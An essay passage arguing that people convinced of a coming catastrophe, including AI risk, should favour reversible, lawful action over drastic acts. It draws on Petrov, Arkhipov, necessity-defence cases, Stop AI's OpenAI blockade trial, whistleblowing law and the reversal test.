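Inaction sometimes can't be undone. Much of the carbon dioxide that people emit this year will stay in the air for centuries. Money spent on avoiding those emissions would also be hard to recover, and economists disagree about which should weigh more. The cautious choice is whichever leaves more ways to correct a mistake, which is not always to delay.

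### Two officers who held back

On 26 September 1983 Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre of the Soviet Union's satellite warning system when it reported the launch of an American missile, followed by four more. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. He later explained that he expected a real first strike to involve far more missiles, that he distrusted the new system, and that ground radar showed nothing. He was never certain that the alarm was false, and three decades later he put the odds at about even. Sunlight on high clouds had triggered it.

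He could probably have been more confident that the alarm was false. Suppose the chance of an American attack that night was one in 10,000, and the chance of a false alarm showing a handful of missiles was one in 500. Such an alarm would be genuine about 5 per cent of the time. If only one real attack in twenty would have begun with so few missiles, the chance that the alarm was genuine falls to about 0.25 per cent.

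People disagree about whether Petrov prevented a war. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, thought Soviet leaders would have retaliated if their officers had told them an attack was under way. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that nobody could have ordered a launch on the evidence of a single system. Russia had an interest in saying so, but Petrov certainly had no authority to launch anything, and if he had reported an attack, other people would have had a chance to catch the mistake.

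The story of Vasili Arkhipov is less certain. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American forces dropped signalling charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface. The US Navy didn't know that the submarine carried a nuclear torpedo (Burr and Blanton, 2002, *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis*). Washington had sent Moscow an explanation of the signals, but it apparently never reached the crew. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2012) describe extreme heat and failing equipment aboard the Soviet submarines. In the usual story, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war had begun and wanted to fire the torpedo. He would normally have needed only one other officer's agreement, according to The National Interest's *Exposed*, but Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, happened to be aboard and was entitled to a say. In some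 accounts, he argued at length until Savitsky calmed down.

Thomas Blanton, the archive's director, summed this up in 2002 as "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world", according to Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers*. The evidence is less definite. The story of an underwater quarrel comes mainly from another officer, Vadim Orlov. History News Network's *Newly Translated Documents Give Fuller Picture of Nuclear Danger* describes a captain who panicked after American tactics had blinded and disoriented him. This fits what Arkhipov recalled, in a 1997 talk in Moscow, about events on the conning tower after the submarine surfaced. The National Security Archive says the talk "implicitly confirms" that the captain could have used the torpedo, which is a weaker claim than saying he tried to.

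Petrov doubted a sensor, and Arkhipov, in either version, doubted that the explosions or the lights meant war. Both could do so and still believe that the United States was dangerous. Each could expect to learn more very soon, because radar would detect real missiles within minutes and the crew of a surfaced submarine could see what the Americans were doing. But their cases are weak evidence that caution usually turns out well, since people celebrate the two men only because the alarms were false. If the missiles had been real, Petrov would have wasted some of his country's few minutes of warning.

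### The legal test of necessity

A believer who wants an outside judgement should seek it before acting, from someone who takes the danger seriously, has nothing to gain from the act and is free to say no. Courts usually judge afterwards, but their test is useful in advance because they have long experience of people who broke the law to prevent something worse. Defendants who plead necessity must typically show that the harm was imminent, that they had no lawful alternative, that they did less harm than they were trying to prevent, and that their belief in all this was reasonable, not just sincere. In California, the burden of proof is on the defendant.

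The most famous case began in July 1884, when the yacht *Mignonette* sank in the South Atlantic and left three men and a 17-year-old cabin boy, Richard Parker, in an open boat. After nearly three weeks, Tom Dudley and Edwin Stephens killed Parker, who was very ill, and all three men ate him. A ship rescued them four days later. The jury found that the men would probably have died otherwise, but the judges held that necessity was no defence to murder. Lord Coleridge asked, "Who is to be the judge of this sort of necessity?" and noted that the weakest person aboard had been chosen. He sentenced Dudley and Stephens to death, but the government reduced the sentence to six months in prison.

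Dudley and Stephens were already starving when they killed. Someone who kills because of a forecast has a weaker case than theirs in every respect except the number of lives at stake. But English law has since allowed something close to an exception to the rule applied in their case. In 2000 the Court of Appeal let surgeons separate conjoined twins, although the operation would kill the weaker girl, because both would die without it. The hospital had asked the court first, so the court, rather than anyone who wanted the operation, judged whether it was necessary.

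Climate protesters have often been unable to argue necessity before a jury. Real Media's *Heathrow Pause verdict*, a sympathetic account, reports that a judge ruled out any defence based on preventing a greater harm for three people accused of conspiring to fly drones near Heathrow in 2019. In Just Stop Oil's *Writing from HMP Styal*, a defendant who represented herself describes pleading both self-defence and necessity, and telling the jury how frightened her climate science lecturers were. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), an American appeals court ruled that protesters who break a law other than the one they object to can never plead necessity, because they can always petition Congress instead. But in 2019 an appeals court in Washington state overturned the conviction of Ken Ward, who had closed a valve on an oil pipeline, because the trial judge had not let him argue necessity.

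These rulings mostly concern imminence and alternatives, so they are not evidence that climate change is harmless. Courts also focus on what the defendants themselves did. In *Sentence R v Daniel Knorr and others* (Judiciary of England and Wales, 2025), a judge told Just Stop Oil supporters that he would sentence them for the conspiracy in their own indictment, not for a wider one involving similar protests. Believers should likewise count only what their own act would change when they estimate D.

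On 22 February 2025, members of Stop AI chained and locked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters and sat down in front of it. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business* (2026), police told them they could carry on if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. They refused, so officers cited them and cut the chain. One of them, a retired teacher named Wynd Kaufmyn, stood trial before a San Francisco jury in 2026. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) reported before the verdict that she intended to plead necessity and had subpoenaed Sam Altman to give evidence, but that the court had quashed the subpoena.

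Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, testified for her, but the jury convicted her on all four charges. NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail* quotes David Krueger, a researcher who supports her, as saying that the jury had rejected the necessity defence. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports a sentence of 14 days, of which she would serve seven. Her lawyer said the judge had dismissed the charge of obstructing business because of free-speech concerns. Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) reports that another Stop AI activist, Guido Reichstadter, had entered the county jail in December 2025 for allegedly defying an order to stay away from OpenAI. International Business Times UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) calls her the first person jailed for an anti-AI protest, but she may only be the first sentenced after a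 trial.

Juries don't explain their verdicts. The blockade did less harm than human extinction would, and Russell's testimony made the fear look more reasonable, but the defense was weak on imminence and lawful alternatives. Chaining the door also seems unlikely to have averted anything, since the protest took place on a Saturday and police soon cut the chain. Kaufmyn later gave good evidence of a lawful alternative when she said Stop AI was turning its attention to the city's legislators because "they're the ones that need to stop those companies".

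### Civil disobedience and whistleblowing

Padlocking a door is hardly a drastic act, because someone can unlock it, though blocking an exit could be deadly in a fire. It belongs to the tradition of civil disobedience, which the philosopher John Rawls defined in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of the law that aims to change a law or policy. He thought it justified when protesters oppose a clear and serious injustice, have already made normal appeals to the majority in good faith and failed, and could accept everyone with an equally good case doing the same. If that would mean too many groups breaking the law at once, he thought they should coordinate. Rawls also expected protesters to accept the legal penalty, as Kaufmyn did, to show their sincerity and their respect for law in general.

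These conditions suit the duty of conservatism. Protesting openly gives other people a chance to object, and having to accept jail discourages anyone who is only half convinced. But Rawls was thinking mainly of violations of basic rights that a community already claims to respect, and people disagree about whether a forecast catastrophe is real. Peter Singer, in *Democracy and Disobedience* (1973), defended disobedience in which protesters ask the majority to reconsider without trying to force it to. A disputed forecast can justify this kind of disobedience, but it gives weaker support to a blockade meant to continue until a company gives in, because the protesters are then in effect making the decision for everyone.

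Some campaigners won't break the law at all. PauseAI US says its volunteers must sign an agreement to remain nonviolent and law-abiding, that it turns away signs with violent imagery, and that it assigns someone to keep the pavement clear. It also says Stop AI's founders set up their own group because PauseAI's leaders wouldn't let them chain themselves to doors.

A hunger strike is usually legal, and the person who bears the harm has chosen it. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) describes Elliot Callender, 22, on the tenth day of a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. Reichstadter had held one there the year before and stopped after 30 days, saying his body was beginning to shut down. Anthropic's chief executive had not responded. The duty of conservatism doesn't strictly cover such protests, but friends who encourage a young person to go on hunger strike share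 responsibility if he dies. They should at least insist on a doctor and agree in advance when the strike will end.

People inside an organisation often have a better option than drastic action, which is to report evidence that outsiders lack. The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who report certain breaches of the law, either internally or to an authority, if they had reasonable grounds to believe the information was true. It covers going public only in narrower circumstances, for example if the authority has failed to act in time or the danger is imminent. In California, a law in force since January 2026 protects some employees of the largest AI developers who report a catastrophic risk to the authorities. These routes let someone else check a claim before acting on it does irreversible damage, although they are little use if the authority is weak or is itself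 the wrongdoer. Prospective whistleblowers should speak to a lawyer first, because the protection depends on who reports what, and to whom.

Daniel Ellsberg had no such protection when he leaked the Pentagon Papers, but he acted with some caution. He offered the history to members of Congress before he gave it to the *New York Times*, and he withheld the volumes on peace negotiations because he feared disrupting them. He also gave himself up and stood trial, and the judge dismissed the charges because of government misconduct.

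### When someone else is planning violence

In November 2025, by Stop AI's account, one of its co-founders assaulted a member who had refused to give him access to the group's funds, and made statements renouncing nonviolence. The member feared that he might get a weapon and use it against employees of AI companies. Stop AI kept him from the money, told the police and expelled him. Others in the group met him that day, and he agreed to acknowledge publicly what he had done. They stayed in contact with him until the evening of 20 November. The next morning they found his home unlocked and empty, and began warning the major AI companies. An outside campaigner also phoned the companies' security teams.

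That same day OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay inside after a 911 call about a man making threats nearby, according to WIRED's *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*. City Journal says it was unclear whether the caller meant the missing man. No attack followed. In April 2026 Fortune reported that the missing man had still not been found.

No one can say whether the warnings prevented anything, but they were justified by the evidence available. A mistaken warning is much easier to correct than a shooting, because police can investigate and find nothing, and a company can reopen its offices the next day. The harm falls mainly on the person reported, who may be innocent or ill, and an encounter with armed police can itself be dangerous. The person giving the warning should therefore separate what they saw and heard from what they fear. In this case, the man reported had not been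 convicted of anything, and accounts of the details soon differed. Stop AI wrote of access to funds and a fear that he might obtain a weapon, whereas City Journal wrote that he had wanted the money to buy one.

Telling the police may not be enough. In 1969 a student at Berkeley told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who briefly detained him. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her two months later. In 1976 the Supreme Court of California ruled that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a patient's intended victim. Friends and fellow campaigners don't usually have that legal duty, but they have the same moral reason to protect an intended victim.

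Anyone who hears of a violent plan should call the emergency services if an attack could be close, and otherwise contact the police and, where possible, the likely target. They should keep any messages and not promise secrecy. Confronting the person alone could be dangerous, but someone the person trusts may be able to stay in touch and help them see a doctor. Stop AI ended its public statement by telling its former leader that its members cared about him and that, as far as they knew, he had not yet crossed a line he couldn't come back from. One critic thought this far too lenient towards someone whom hundreds of people feared, and it may have been, but a person who thinks it is too late to turn back has less reason to stop.

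### Whether doing nothing is safer

The main objection to this caution is that doing nothing is also a choice, and people may die because of it. Suppose the risk of extinction is 2 per cent a year. A month then carries a risk of about 0.17 of a percentage point, or 13 million expected deaths. Postponing an act loses only the share of those lives that the act would have saved. If the act would have removed a hundredth of the risk, a month's delay means about 130,000 more expected deaths. That is still a terrible loss, and a believer who waits should gain some useful information from the delay.

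Research on status quo bias, a preference for the existing state of affairs just because it exists, supports the objection. In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988), William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser asked people how they would invest an imaginary inheritance. More people chose an option when told that the money was already invested that way. Someone who calls restraint "caution" may likewise prefer it only because they are used to the danger.

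In *The Reversal Test* (2006), Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to detect status quo bias. When people say that increasing some quantity would be bad, we can ask whether decreasing it would be bad too. If they say yes, they should explain why the present amount happens to be about right. For example, a minister might oppose both stricter and laxer safety rules for laboratories. Unless the minister can say why today's rules are close to ideal, status quo bias is a likely explanation.

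Bostrom and Ord also describe a "double reversal" test. In their example, a pollutant in the water supply is about to lower everyone's intelligence, and people counteract it with a treatment that raises intelligence permanently. Later the pollutant disappears, leaving intelligence above its old level. If nobody would then want to undo the treatment, it is hard to argue that raising intelligence would have been bad in the first place.

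The test is a good reply to people who are complacent about a danger, but a poor argument for a drastic act. It compares levels of something, such as the strictness of a rule, and Bostrom and Ord accept that the downsides or risks of moving from one level to another can be a good reason to stay put. With a drastic act, those downsides include the harm it does to people.

When the existing course is itself dangerous, caution requires stronger lawful effort to change it. A drastic act should be compared with the best lawful use of the same person's time, not with doing nothing. Suppose the act would lower the risk by 0.002 of a percentage point, while ten years of research, organising or legal work would lower it by 0.005. A believer who commits the act and spends those years in prison leaves the risk 0.003 of a point higher than it could have been. That means 240,000 more expected deaths,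 before counting anyone the act harms. These numbers are as uncertain as the others, but a believer who has never estimated what lawful work could achieve has no basis for saying that only the drastic act would help.

Lawful effort can have results even when it looks hopeless to the people making it. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky argues that only law could stop superhuman AI. He recalls being asked about a proposed national ban on new data centres and answering that an AI in another country could be just as deadly. The proposal's backers later added a ban on exporting AI chips to countries without similar rules. He can't be sure his answer was the reason, and the export ban is still only a proposal. But his answer harmed nobody, and if the ban becomes law and turns out to be a mistake, a legislature can repeal it.

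Some people have no lawful option, because they live under a dictatorship or because a dam will burst tonight. They have a stronger case for breaking the law, but they can still choose how to act. Opening a floodgate after warning the farmers downstream is better than opening it without warning them, and hiding a dictator's intended victims requires much less confidence about the future than trying to kill the dictator.
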